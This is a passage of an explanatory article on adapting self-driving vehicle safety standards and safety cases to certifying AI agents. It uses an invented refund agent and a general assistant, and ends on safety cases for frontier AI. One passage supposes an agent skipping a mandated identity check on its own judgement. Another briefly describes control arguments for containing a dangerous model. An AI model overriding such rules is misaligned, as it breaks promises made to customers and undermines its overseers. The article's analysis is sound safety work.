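# Self-driving vehicle safety standards (UL 4600 and ISO 21448) as models for certifying software agents

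## The vehicle standards and the software agents they might be applied to

UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are safety standards for self-driving vehicles. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), requires the maker of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers harm caused by inadequacies in a vehicle's specification or abilities rather than by a breakdown.

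Software agents are AI models that are given tools and permissions and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no approval of individual steps. An agent may answer a company's email, change a database or pay a bill. Certifying that an agent is safe enough to use raises several problems that vehicle engineers faced first, so the two vehicle standards are a natural place to look for a model.

### Why driverless cars needed new standards

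The older baseline is ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, whose second edition dates from 2018. It covers faults such as a dead sensor or a defect in the braking software. Engineers who follow it list the dangerous events that faults could lead to and rate each one by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could still avert the harm (controllability). These ratings produce an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that this level sets how rigorous and how independent the development and checking must be.

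That scheme suits a car with a driver. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that it rests on the unstated assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. They add that controllability is awkward to rate when nobody is in the vehicle.

A self-driving car can also do something dangerous when every part is working. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The system was never good enough at telling signs from cars to recognize that sign. ISO calls such a limit in ability, or a gap in the specification, a functional insufficiency. The absence of unreasonable risk from these insufficiencies is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and engineers often call the standard itself SOTIF. According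 to ISO, the problem is particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

The cause of a hazard determines which standard applies. In ISO's table of causes, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard, covers attacks on security vulnerabilities. Eye damage from a laser sensor has its own standard. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms, and confusing controls and displays. Both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 cover foreseeable misuse.

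UL 4600 provides a framework for arguing that the vehicle as a whole is safe. Such an argument is called a safety case, and Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said, "We're standardizing the safety case." Work on the standard began in the months after a prototype Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that a UL programme manager approached Mike Wagner, head of the safety firm Edge Case Research, after Wagner gave a talk at a UL event that April. The industry had not settled on a technology, so the standard prescribes none. Most of the first edition's 281 pages are prompts listing what a safety case has to consider where relevant, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt.

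UL 4600 does not replace the ISO standards. A company can offer its conformity with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as part of its UL 4600 safety case, but UL's *Intent and key principles* says the company does not have to use those particular standards. The same summary says that UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk.

The standards also differ in how much human supervision they assume. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At level 2, the system steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. At level 4, it drives and handles emergencies itself, but only under limited conditions. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) observed that ISO 26262 and the version of ISO 21448 then in use presumed a supervising human,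 whereas UL 4600 addressed levels 4 and 5. ISO has since widened ISO 21448 to all levels of driving automation, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) still judges the two ISO standards insufficient for levels 3 to 5 and supplements them with UL 4600 and a newer ISO document on automated driving.

A fourth document, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI components in a vehicle. It adds, among other things, a model of how AI errors arise and guidance on managing training data.

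### Harm, hazard, risk and loss

In ISO 26262, harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO 21448 keeps most of these definitions but changes that of a hazard. ISO 26262 ties a hazard to "malfunctioning" behaviour, and ISO 21448 replaces that word with "hazardous", so a vehicle working exactly as built can count as a source of harm. The goal in both standards is the absence of unreasonable risk rather than zero risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards.

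This definition of harm excludes damage to property. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) contrasts it with the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a more general safety document, which includes property damage. UL 4600 uses a broader term, loss, which Koopman and Widen summarise as any substantive adverse outcome, from damage to property or the environment up to human death. UL 4600 defines risk as the probability and severity of a loss.

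The choice between "harm" and "loss" matters for software agents. An agent that sends money to the wrong account injures nobody, so it causes no harm under the ISO definition, but it probably causes a loss under UL's. Even "loss" has to be read broadly. Missing money is close to damaged property, but it is less obvious where a leaked medical record would fit. A standard for agents would have to settle what counts as harm or loss before anyone could rate hazards.

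A voluntary standard is one that nobody has to follow unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. Conformity assessment is any check, by anyone, of whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Certification is conformity assessment in which an independent body does the check and attests the result in writing.

UL 4600 provides for conformity assessment but does not lead to a special certificate. The company assesses itself, and then an independent assessor, who may be one of its own employees, examines the result. When the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, describes it as something companies may use for guidance and gives the robotaxi company Waymo as an example. A certification scheme for software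 agents modelled on UL 4600 would therefore have to add a certificate.

### Editions and scope

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) revised the requirements for safety cases, risk and sensors, among other changes. A third edition followed on 17 March 2023, and its main addition was autonomous trucking, as announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). At launch, UL expected to update the standard about once a year, but the third edition was still the latest on sale in June 2026.

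ISO 21448 was first published in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification (the "PAS" in ISO/PAS 8800). According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), ISO issues a PAS quickly to meet a market need and must turn it into a full standard within six years or withdraw it. The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), came out in June 2022 and added a clause on what happens after the function reaches its users. ISO listed it for revision on 14 October 2025, and by 3 July 2026 the revision had reached the working-draft stage, an early one. The draft's listed scope is the same as in 2022, so there is no sign yet of an extension beyond road vehicles. The position of ISO/PAS 8800 is less certain, because ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 but its catalogue shows both successor projects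 as abandoned.

The scope of UL 4600 has narrowed, which directly affects how it might apply to software. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) presented the first edition as a "generalized autonomous system standard framework", with light road vehicles as the concrete example. UL expected many of the prompts to apply to other kinds of autonomous system, but had not specifically tried to write prompts for them. The second edition kept the general wording. The third edition (UL, 2023) limits the scope to "vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode".

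UL's summary of the standard gives a slightly broader scope, "fully autonomous systems that move", which includes mining and farm machines and small drones. A program that answers email does not move in that sense, so a certifier of software agents cannot claim conformity with UL 4600 as it now stands. The certifier can still borrow its method, and can cite the first edition as evidence that the method was originally considered general. ISO 21448 is even narrower, applying to functions of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

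### Two agents and the case for borrowing

In *AI Agents, Liability and Lessons from the Automated Vehicles Act* (2025), the European policy organisation Interface describes agents, much as engineers do, as systems that plan and carry out a sequence of actions for a user without continuous supervision, following steps that no programmer set in advance. This description covers a wide range of products, and two invented examples fall near opposite ends of it.

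The refund agent works for an online shop. It reads one mailbox, looks up orders in one database and pays refunds of up to 200 dollars. If a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent finds the order, decides whether the complaint qualifies and, if it does, sends the money.

The general assistant belongs to a private user. It has a browser, an email account, a payment card and a command line (a text interface for running programs and changing files). It does whatever task its user sets, such as booking a trip one day and sorting ten years of tax records the next.

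UL 4600 calls the thing being assessed the "item", which includes any infrastructure, service or support process on which safety depends. The refund agent's item is easy to list: the model, its instructions, the mailbox, the database, the payment system and the spending limit. The general assistant's item is much harder to list completely, because the assistant may come to depend on any website it visits.

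The argument for applying vehicle safety standards to software agents is that driverless cars and software agents both act without step-by-step supervision, rely on learned components that nobody can fully specify, and meet situations that nobody listed beforehand.

The two examples fit the premise about supervision because they were defined that way, but only some real products do. Interface noted in 2025 that even the most advanced agents on the market still needed regular check-ins and sign-off from their users. UL wrote UL 4600 for operation without a human supervisor, and the standard does not cover whether a supervisor can do the job well. An agent whose safety depends on a person clicking "approve" before each payment is more like a level 2 car than a robotaxi, and UL 4600 offers little help in assessing whether that person is paying attention.

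Self-driving vehicles and software agents are most alike in their learned components. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that such a component imitates a desired behaviour from data, without anyone specifying the underlying relationships. Engineers therefore cannot determine its behaviour from a design document, and established methods of analysis do not carry over directly. Further training on a specific task changes the model again and invalidates earlier proofs of safety. All of this applies to the language model inside an agent. However, neither system has to be made entirely of learned components. The refund agent's 200-dollar limit can be set in ordinary code that the model cannot change, much as a vehicle can carry a separate checker that can reject what the driving software proposes.

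In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) applied vehicle standards to proposals for using language models to help control a vehicle. They were able to classify slow response times under ISO 21448 and alignment-related problems, which concern whether a model pursues the aims its designers intended, under ISO/PAS 8800. They found that significant challenges limit how well the proposals work where safety depends on a real-time response. Their ability to sort these problems using the standards is modest support for using the same categories elsewhere.

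UL 4600's scope includes unlisted situations, such as a car parking in an open field among cows and hay bales, or arriving at a fire where crowds, hoses and falling debris fill the street. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that dragged downed power lines along a street and one that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Often the vehicle had hit nothing but had stopped as a precaution in the way of a fire engine. Koopman and Widen conclude that existing standards and terminology only partly address such problems, even for the vehicles they were written for, so a certifier of software agents would be adopting an unfinished method.

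Software agents also encounter situations their developers did not anticipate. A customer may forward the refund agent a long dispute about three orders, one of them placed with another shop, and the general assistant may land on a website that did not exist during testing. Interface, which uses the comparison with vehicles to argue about legal liability, concedes that cars differ from agents in having a physical body and a narrower scope. The difference in scope matters more for certification. In an unfamiliar situation, a car can still take only a few kinds of action, such as steering, braking or stopping, and engineers can study each of them. The general assistant can send, buy, delete or publish through any service that accepts its user's password.

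## The safety case and the meaning of acceptable safety in UL 4600

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented UL 4600 to a mine-safety group for Edge Case Research, summarized each part as a question: "What does safe mean?" for claims, "Why do we think it's safe?" for arguments, and "Where's the data?" for evidence.

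The maker starts with a top claim about the whole system. At Uber's self-driving unit, the top claim was that the vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads", as the unit's head of safety told Mobility Engineering Technology in 2020. No single test can establish a claim this broad, so the maker divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough for a test result, an inspection or an analysis to support directly. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the practice to British rules on major accident hazards in the chemical industry. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

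Aurora, a developer of self-driving systems, calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia" and a claim without evidence "baseless". Suppose the refund agent scores 94 per cent on a customer-service test. The score is trivia in Aurora's sense until the shop states which claim it supports, such as that the agent rarely pays refunds customers aren't owed. The shop would then have to explain why the test measures how often that happens.

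These arguments are usually inductive, so true premises make the conclusion more credible without proving it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises would, if true, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. After release, a change in the world can make a premise false, so a valid argument can stop being sound even though its reasoning hasn't changed. For example, the shop might argue from the premise that only customers write to the refund mailbox. If it later prints the address on its supplier contracts and suppliers start writing to it, that premise becomes false and the argument is no longer sound.

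Wagner and Carlan also published the upper levels of a template that makers can adapt. Its top claim is that the "autonomous driver", the system that drives the vehicle, is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to function. Three arguments support this claim. The first is that the organisation manages safety well and has a sound safety culture, which gives a reader grounds to trust everything else. The second is that the engineers designed and tested the system rigorously against the hazards they identified. The third is that the maker deals properly with hazards that emerge in operation.

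The template's guidance on the organisation warns against setting low safety goals at release on the excuse that later updates will fix the bugs, and against neglecting well-known engineering practice on the excuse that good practice for machine learning is still developing. Both excuses are at least as tempting for software agents, which a developer can update without a recall. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a language model's judgement about broken lamps, but restricting what a program may do with a payment account is ordinary software engineering, and the shop should have to show in its safety case that it has done this.

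### Prompt elements and justified omissions

UL 4600 lets the manufacturer decide how to structure the safety case and focuses on what it has to cover. Each clause states a requirement and then lists "prompt elements", which UL grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, in descending order of obligation. Koopman compared this approach to a standard for infusion pumps (devices that deliver drugs into a patient's body), which helps manufacturers avoid overlooking a known hazard.

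Section 8.4.1 of the free UL 4600 voting draft dated 13 December 2019 (UL, 2019) requires the maker to support a claim that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well. The draft differs from the first edition only in minor ways. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the evidence must include at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system missed) and false positives (objects it detected that were not there). The maker may add other relevant measurements and choose how to test.

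The same two rates suit the refund agent. A false positive is a refund the agent pays when none is owed, and a false negative is a refund it wrongly refuses. Asking for both rates prevents an agent from scoring well by refusing every request, which would give it no false positives.

Makers do not have to act on every prompt. "You only have to do the stuff that matters," Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and it expects design teams to add anything else relevant to their own vehicle and its ODD.

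A maker can often deal with a difficult topic by excluding it from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle not designed to drive in snow. The safety case must still cover snow, because it may fall unforecast during a trip. The maker might argue that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and give evidence that snow is rare enough in that location for the added risk of such stops to be acceptable. In another of UL's examples, a maker excludes unpaved roads by restricting the vehicle to mapped areas. The maker must then show that it will quickly notice when a paved road has temporarily lost its markings during resurfacing.

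This rule applies to agents with almost no change. If the shop excluded emails that are not in English, it would have to show that the agent recognises them and passes them to staff, and that the extra wait for those customers is acceptable. Stating that the agent "supports English only" would not be enough to meet the standard, because customers will send emails in other languages anyway.

The prompts carry over less well. Many record what engineers have learned about roads, and somebody would have to write equivalents for refunds. These might cover a customer who quotes another customer's order number, a product recall that brings in a month's worth of requests overnight, or two members of a household who complain about the same lamp within a minute of each other, in which case the agent could pay both. The list would be short at first and grow as shops reported what went wrong.

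### Who checks the safety case

According to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case in the company's self-assessment. An independent assessor then mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm such as Intertek or Lloyd's Register for this audit, rather than an employee.

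The independence therefore applies mostly to the audit, while colleagues of the people who built the system make the hardest technical judgements. For the refund agent, an assessor would confirm that the claim about wrongful payments has a test report behind it. The shop's own developers would mainly be the ones to judge whether the emails in that test resembled those customers really send.

Later work has tried to make the examination of evidence more systematic. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro et al., 2025) proposes a bottom-up way to judge how well the evidence supports each claim. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) sets out a three-stage method that compares the argument with previously reviewed safety cases and separately evaluates the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied it to safety cases from several vehicle developers. A certifier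 of agents could use the method's evaluation of evidence now, but would have few reviewed safety cases for agents to compare with.

According to Koopman's FAQ, a maker need not show its safety case to anyone outside the company, and the assessment report states how far the maker conformed to the standard without including the safety case's contents. The Robot Report quoted UL as saying that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle" but promotes more rigorous engineering.

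### Unreasonable risk, one hazard at a time

A safety case supports a top-level claim that the system is safe, but the standards define "safe" differently. In ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, engineers in the car industry usually apply this definition by identifying the hazards, analysing the risk of each one and reducing it until no individual hazard presents an unreasonable risk. The engineers then treat the system as safe. Neither ISO standard explicitly requires them to add up the risks that remain.

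American regulators also tend to work on one problem at a time. In a companion paper for the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* (2024), Koopman and Widen list the factors used in the United States to judge whether a risk is unreasonable, including the product's usefulness, the number of people exposed, the severity and likelihood of harm, and whether a better design was feasible. The main remedy is a recall, which usually targets a specific dangerous behaviour after several incidents.

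This makes the absence of unreasonable risk a fairly low bar. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares it to food that is non-toxic but may still not be edible. On this reading, a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk if it is not dangerous enough to recall.

The definition also leaves open who decides which risks are unreasonable. ISO refers to society's moral standards, but Wagner and Carlan, explaining how makers set acceptance criteria under ISO 21448, write that what counts as unreasonable depends on the organisation's appetite for risk. For cars, traffic law and a long record of recalls narrow the gap between society's standards and the organisation's appetite. Agents have no comparable record. The public has no settled view of how many misdirected emails per million are reasonable, or how much of a stranger's time an agent may waste with unnecessary messages, so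 the organisation's appetite for risk would mostly determine what is acceptable.

A certifier would also have to replace ISO's "harm" with UL's broader "loss", or the refund agent would pass almost automatically. The shop could then list the agent's hazards and examine them one at a time. The general assistant would still be hard to assess because its hazards aren't known in advance.

### Acceptable risk over the whole item

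UL 4600 defines a system as safe if the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable at the level of the whole item, "as defined by the safety case". The standard sets no acceptable level, so the maker chooses the threshold and has to argue for it.

The standard also highly recommends adding up the risk from every hazard. The risk from each hazard is the number of losses it is expected to cause in a month multiplied by their severity. The hazard-by-hazard approach compares each of these risks with the same limit, while the summing approach compares their total with a limit for the whole item. Twenty hazards that each reach 90 per cent of the single-hazard limit all pass the hazard-by-hazard test, although their total risk is eighteen times that limit.

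The sum is easier to calculate for the refund agent than for a car because the agent's errors can be measured in money. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests a month, averaging 60 dollars each. If it wrongly pays 10 of them, the shop loses 600 dollars. If it wrongly refuses 20, customers lose 1,200 dollars. The total is 1,800 dollars a month, which the shop can compare with its limit.

Other losses are harder to add to the sum. Suppose the agent also sends one customer's order history to another person about once in ten months. Including that event means putting a price on the customer's privacy, and the customer might name a very different price from the shop. Rare disasters are also hard to include. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety*, multiplies a near-zero probability by catastrophic consequences and writes three question marks as the answer. Nobody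 can measure that probability well, and an error in it would outweigh everything else in the sum.

Letting each shop choose its own threshold would be a bigger problem for certification. Two shops could both conform even if one accepted a loss of 500 dollars a month and the other accepted 50,000. Since the assessment report does not disclose the safety case's contents, a customer or an insurer could not tell which threshold each shop had chosen. A certificate for agents would have to state the threshold publicly, or the certifier would have to set one.

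### Comparison with human drivers

A third definition, positive risk balance, requires an automated vehicle to cause no more harm than human drivers would, and ideally less. The idea comes from a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. The public may want a wider margin. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* cites research from 2018 which found that a vehicle four or five times as safe as a human driver would be tolerable, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

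It is difficult to compare a vehicle fairly with human drivers. Koopman and Widen describe a new robotaxi driving on empty city streets in good weather. Comparing its record with the national average would be misleading because that average includes old cars, snow, dangerous rural roads and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a careless choice of roads could create or hide a fivefold safety advantage. Deaths per mile are also so rare that a new fleet needs years of driving before its death rate can be meaningfully compared with that of human drivers.

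A comparison can also mislead through what Koopman and Widen call risk subsidy. Suppose a maker adds automatic emergency braking to a car, making it safer, and then adds self-driving software that makes it somewhat more dangerous. The car may still be safer than the average car on the road, and the maker may credit the software, although the car would be safer with the emergency braking and a human driver. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of early users of one automation feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off.

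The refund agent has a human baseline because clerks used to do its job. The shop recorded what the clerks decided but not whether they were right, so someone would have to recheck a sample of old decisions. The comparison must also use the same mix of requests. If the agent takes the simple cases and leaves the disputes to staff, its error rate will look better than theirs for that reason alone. Risk subsidy can also occur here. If the shop introduces a check for duplicate payments in the same week as the agent, losses may fall because of the check, and clerks with the same check might have done better than the agent.

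Even a fair average doesn't show that every copy of an agent may make the same mistake, whereas clerks make different mistakes on different days. Koopman and Widen make this point about fleets that use a single computer driver, where a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. Likewise, an agent that misreads a refund policy could make hundreds of wrong payments before anyone notices.

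The general assistant mostly lacks a human baseline, because no occupation consists of doing any task with another person's passwords and payment card. The user could serve as the baseline for some tasks, such as booking a trip, but few people record their own booking errors. Other tasks would not be done without the assistant. If a user has it write to 300 landlords in an afternoon, the user alone would probably have written to ten, and it is unclear whether to compare losses per message, per afternoon or per flat found. A certifier could collect baselines for a few common tasks, but good results on those would not establish a positive risk balance for the whole product.

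### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen consider reducing total harm desirable but not enough. In 2024 they proposed new definitions, under which a system is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all of its safety constraints. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or another aspect of the system. Stakeholders include anyone a loss might affect, such as passengers and pedestrians.

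Koopman and Widen give the example of a driving-automation system that was recalled after its maker programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. They ask the reader to imagine a study showing that rolling stops make roads safer overall because fewer cars are hit from behind. They expect that people would still see the system as an unreasonable risk, since the maker would have programmed it to break traffic law. If such a car then hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the net benefit would be a poor defence. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics* makes the same point about people, arguing that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide.

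In their other example, total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. For illustration, a town that had 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, would now have 50, including 40 pedestrians. This is a large improvement whether measured by a sum of risk or by positive risk balance. But pedestrians, who may gain nothing from the technology, now face twice the danger. Koopman and Widen would account for this with a constraint on who bears the risk.

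The refund agent can shift losses in the same way. Suppose the shop from the earlier calculation makes its agent stricter. Wrong payments fall from 10 a month to 2, which cuts the shop's loss from 600 dollars to 120. Wrong refusals rise from 20 to 25, which raises the customers' loss from 1,200 dollars to 1,500. The total loss drops from 1,800 dollars to 1,620, so the agent is safer by that measure, even though customers are worse off. A constraint that customers must lose no more than before would rule out this change.

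An agent might also commit the equivalent of a rolling stop by skipping the shop's identity check whenever it judges a customer to be genuine. This might even lower total losses, because fewer honest customers would give up halfway, but the agent would still be breaking a rule that the shop had promised its customers to follow. In his 2025 slides on computer-based system safety, Koopman hypothesises that people judge each crash by asking whether they would have avoided it. A customer whose order history has gone to a stranger may reason in the same way, and an average error rate will not be much comfort.

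Constraints suit agents for three further reasons. The shop can prohibit sending order details to anyone but the buyer without having to put a dollar value on a leaked order history. Many constraints also work without a human baseline. Ordinary code can enforce some of them completely, which is seldom possible for a constraint on how a car behaves in traffic.

A drawback of the proposal is that somebody must find the stakeholders, collect their requirements and decide what to do when these conflict. Customers want quick refunds and the shop wants few fraudulent ones, and a system may be unable to meet strict constraints on both. Requiring it to meet every constraint doesn't help anyone decide which to relax. A maker that draws up its own list can also leave out inconvenient constraints, much as it can choose a lenient threshold under UL 4600. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as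 the start of a discussion, and the third edition of UL 4600 was published before them.

Certifiers can combine this approach with the older ones. Koopman and Widen allow the absence of unreasonable risk, positive risk balance and a limit on total risk to serve as constraints alongside others. This combination looks the most workable for agents. A limit on total risk can cover losses that people readily express in money, a comparison with human performance can apply where a baseline exists, and specific prohibitions can cover the rest.

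### A safety case for the refund agent

The fragment below uses such a mixture, with invented figures. The shop has added some controls to the agent's basic design. The fragment's top claim is that the refund agent is acceptably safe to decide refund requests of up to 200 dollars from this shop's customers, in this mailbox, without a person approving each payment. "Acceptably safe" means that expected losses to the shop and its customers stay below 2,000 dollars a month, that customers lose no more through wrong refusals than when staff made the decisions, and that the agent sends order details only to the buyer.

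| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The shop has identified the important ways in which the agent can cause loss. | An analysis of everything the agent can do (read emails, look up orders, pay, reply); a year of complaints about refunds; written answers to a list of prompts |
| 2. Whatever the model decides, it cannot pay more than 200 dollars per refund or 4,000 dollars a day, pay into any account except the one that paid for the order, or email anyone except the buyer at the address on the order. | Inspection of the code that enforces these limits; deliberate attempts to exceed each one; a check of the agent's access permissions |
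| 3. The agent wrongly pays no more than 1 per cent of requests and wrongly refuses no more than 2 per cent. | Results on past requests that two experienced staff members judged separately, with disputes over several orders reported on their own |
| 4. The losses that remain meet the limits in the top claim. | The sum of expected losses over all identified hazards; a comparison with staff decisions on the same mix of requests |

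The argument starts with the list of hazards, moves to the controls on them, and ends with the risk that remains. Sub-claim 2 has the strongest support because it concerns ordinary code and does not depend on the model's judgement. Without the daily limit, a fault that made the agent approve 1,000 refunds at the 200-dollar maximum would cost the shop 200,000 dollars. With the limit, the shop can lose at most 4,000 dollars before someone looks at the accounts the next morning.

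An assessor should question whether the two staff members are right when they agree and whether future requests will resemble past ones, since sub-claim 3 depends on both. The second premise will fail if fraudsters learn how the agent decides. Sub-claim 1 is the weakest because no evidence can show that a list of hazards is complete. However, the agent's small set of possible actions makes a serious omission less likely.

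A full safety case would also need claims about the shop itself, such as who may change the agent's instructions, and safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation to check whether a claim still holds.

### The same sub-claims for the general assistant

UL 4600 assumes that the item travels from a well-defined starting state to a well-defined end state, which a person may choose, as a passenger chooses a destination. The refund agent fits this description because it starts when an email arrives and ends when it has paid the refund, refused it or passed the request to staff. The general assistant fits it only for some tasks. A booked flight is a clear end state, but the user and the developer may describe the end state of "sort out my tax records" differently.

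Even the top claim is difficult to write for the general assistant. The refund agent's claim names a function, a mailbox and a group of customers, but the general assistant's maker would have to claim that it is acceptably safe for any task its user requests, in any setting the task requires. UL 4600 does not help define the function, because it leaves the specific function of a product, such as cleaning surfaces or delivering fragile cargo, to separate end-product standards. Somebody could write such a standard for refund agents, but it is hard to see what one for an assistant with no particular function would contain.

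The maker cannot write sub-claim 1, that it has identified the important ways of causing loss, in a form that evidence could support. It can list the assistant's tools, but the hazards also depend on the user's files and task, which the maker has not seen. For example, the same command-line instruction can delete a duplicate photograph or the only copy of a dissertation.

Part of sub-claim 2 can still be supported. The card issuer can cap spending, and the maker can test that the cap holds, so a claim such as "the assistant cannot spend more than 500 dollars a month on this card" is as well supported as anything in the refund agent's case. The maker can also withhold some permissions. But the most serious losses may not involve payments. A spending cap does not limit the damage from an email to the wrong person, a published document or an accepted contract, and blocking all email and publishing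 would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

To support sub-claim 3, the maker needs a set of decisions and somebody who can tell which were right. It can get both for a named task, and could claim, for example, that the assistant books the wrong travel date in fewer than one trip in 500. For all tasks together, the maker would need to know how often users will ask for each kind of task, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. A single error rate would also mix trivial errors with ruinous ones.

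Without the first and third sub-claims, the maker has nothing to add up for the fourth. It does not know the terms of the sum, many of them have no agreed value, and there is no human record to compare with the result. The maker could still write a supported safety case for a narrower product, such as an assistant that only books travel, under a spending cap and with no access to the user's files. UL's rule on exclusions would then apply to everything the maker had removed, so it would have to show, for example, what the assistant does when a user asks for help with taxes.

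## Safety cases for general-purpose AI and the dispute over them

The maker of the general assistant could write a supported safety case only for a narrower product. Researchers who applied safety cases to general-purpose AI models faced the same difficulty, but they left the models' uses open and limited the harms the case covered, usually to catastrophes such as an attack with a biological weapon. This made it possible to write a safety case, but some safety engineers think such a case leaves out much of what made the method useful.

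### The 2024 proposals

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a specific setting. The case covers a limited period, and the probability of catastrophe during that period must stay below a threshold such as 0.1 per cent. A catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes to be prevented and justifies any assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together.

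Clymer and colleagues group the supporting arguments into four types. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Testers work out how a catastrophe might happen, devise tasks that the model would have to master first, and show that it fails them even after being trained on them. A control argument relies on measures that contain a potentially dangerous model. A trustworthiness argument is that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved at least as credible as human experts.

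*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its illustrative objective is that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test of a new model could measure a probability that small, so the figure would have to rest on a chain of judgements. According to the paper, the setting will often be widespread deployment, in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. Under UL 4600, by contrast, the maker should state and defend the limits of the vehicle's operating environment.

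A safety case about catastrophic harm would do little to help certify an ordinary agent, because the refund agent could pay the wrong customer every day for a year without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

### Cases for models and cases for products

A vehicle safety case always concerns a product in a setting, whereas much of the work on general-purpose AI concerns a model, before anyone has decided what to build with it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "downstream" safety and the second "upstream" safety. Its BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), developed at the University of York, is an attempt to connect the two in one safety case.

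It has four linked parts. An ethical argument at the top covers whether the benefits, the risks and the limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. A system argument supports the ethical argument and covers the product, its safeguards and its behaviour inside and outside its intended operating conditions. The system argument draws on an argument about a model trained for one purpose, an argument about a general-purpose model, or both.

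The York group uses software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, to illustrate the link between a hazard and a model. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm the patient. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers changed the training to penalise large dose changes and gave the model information about relative changes in dose, and the rate fell to 8 per cent.

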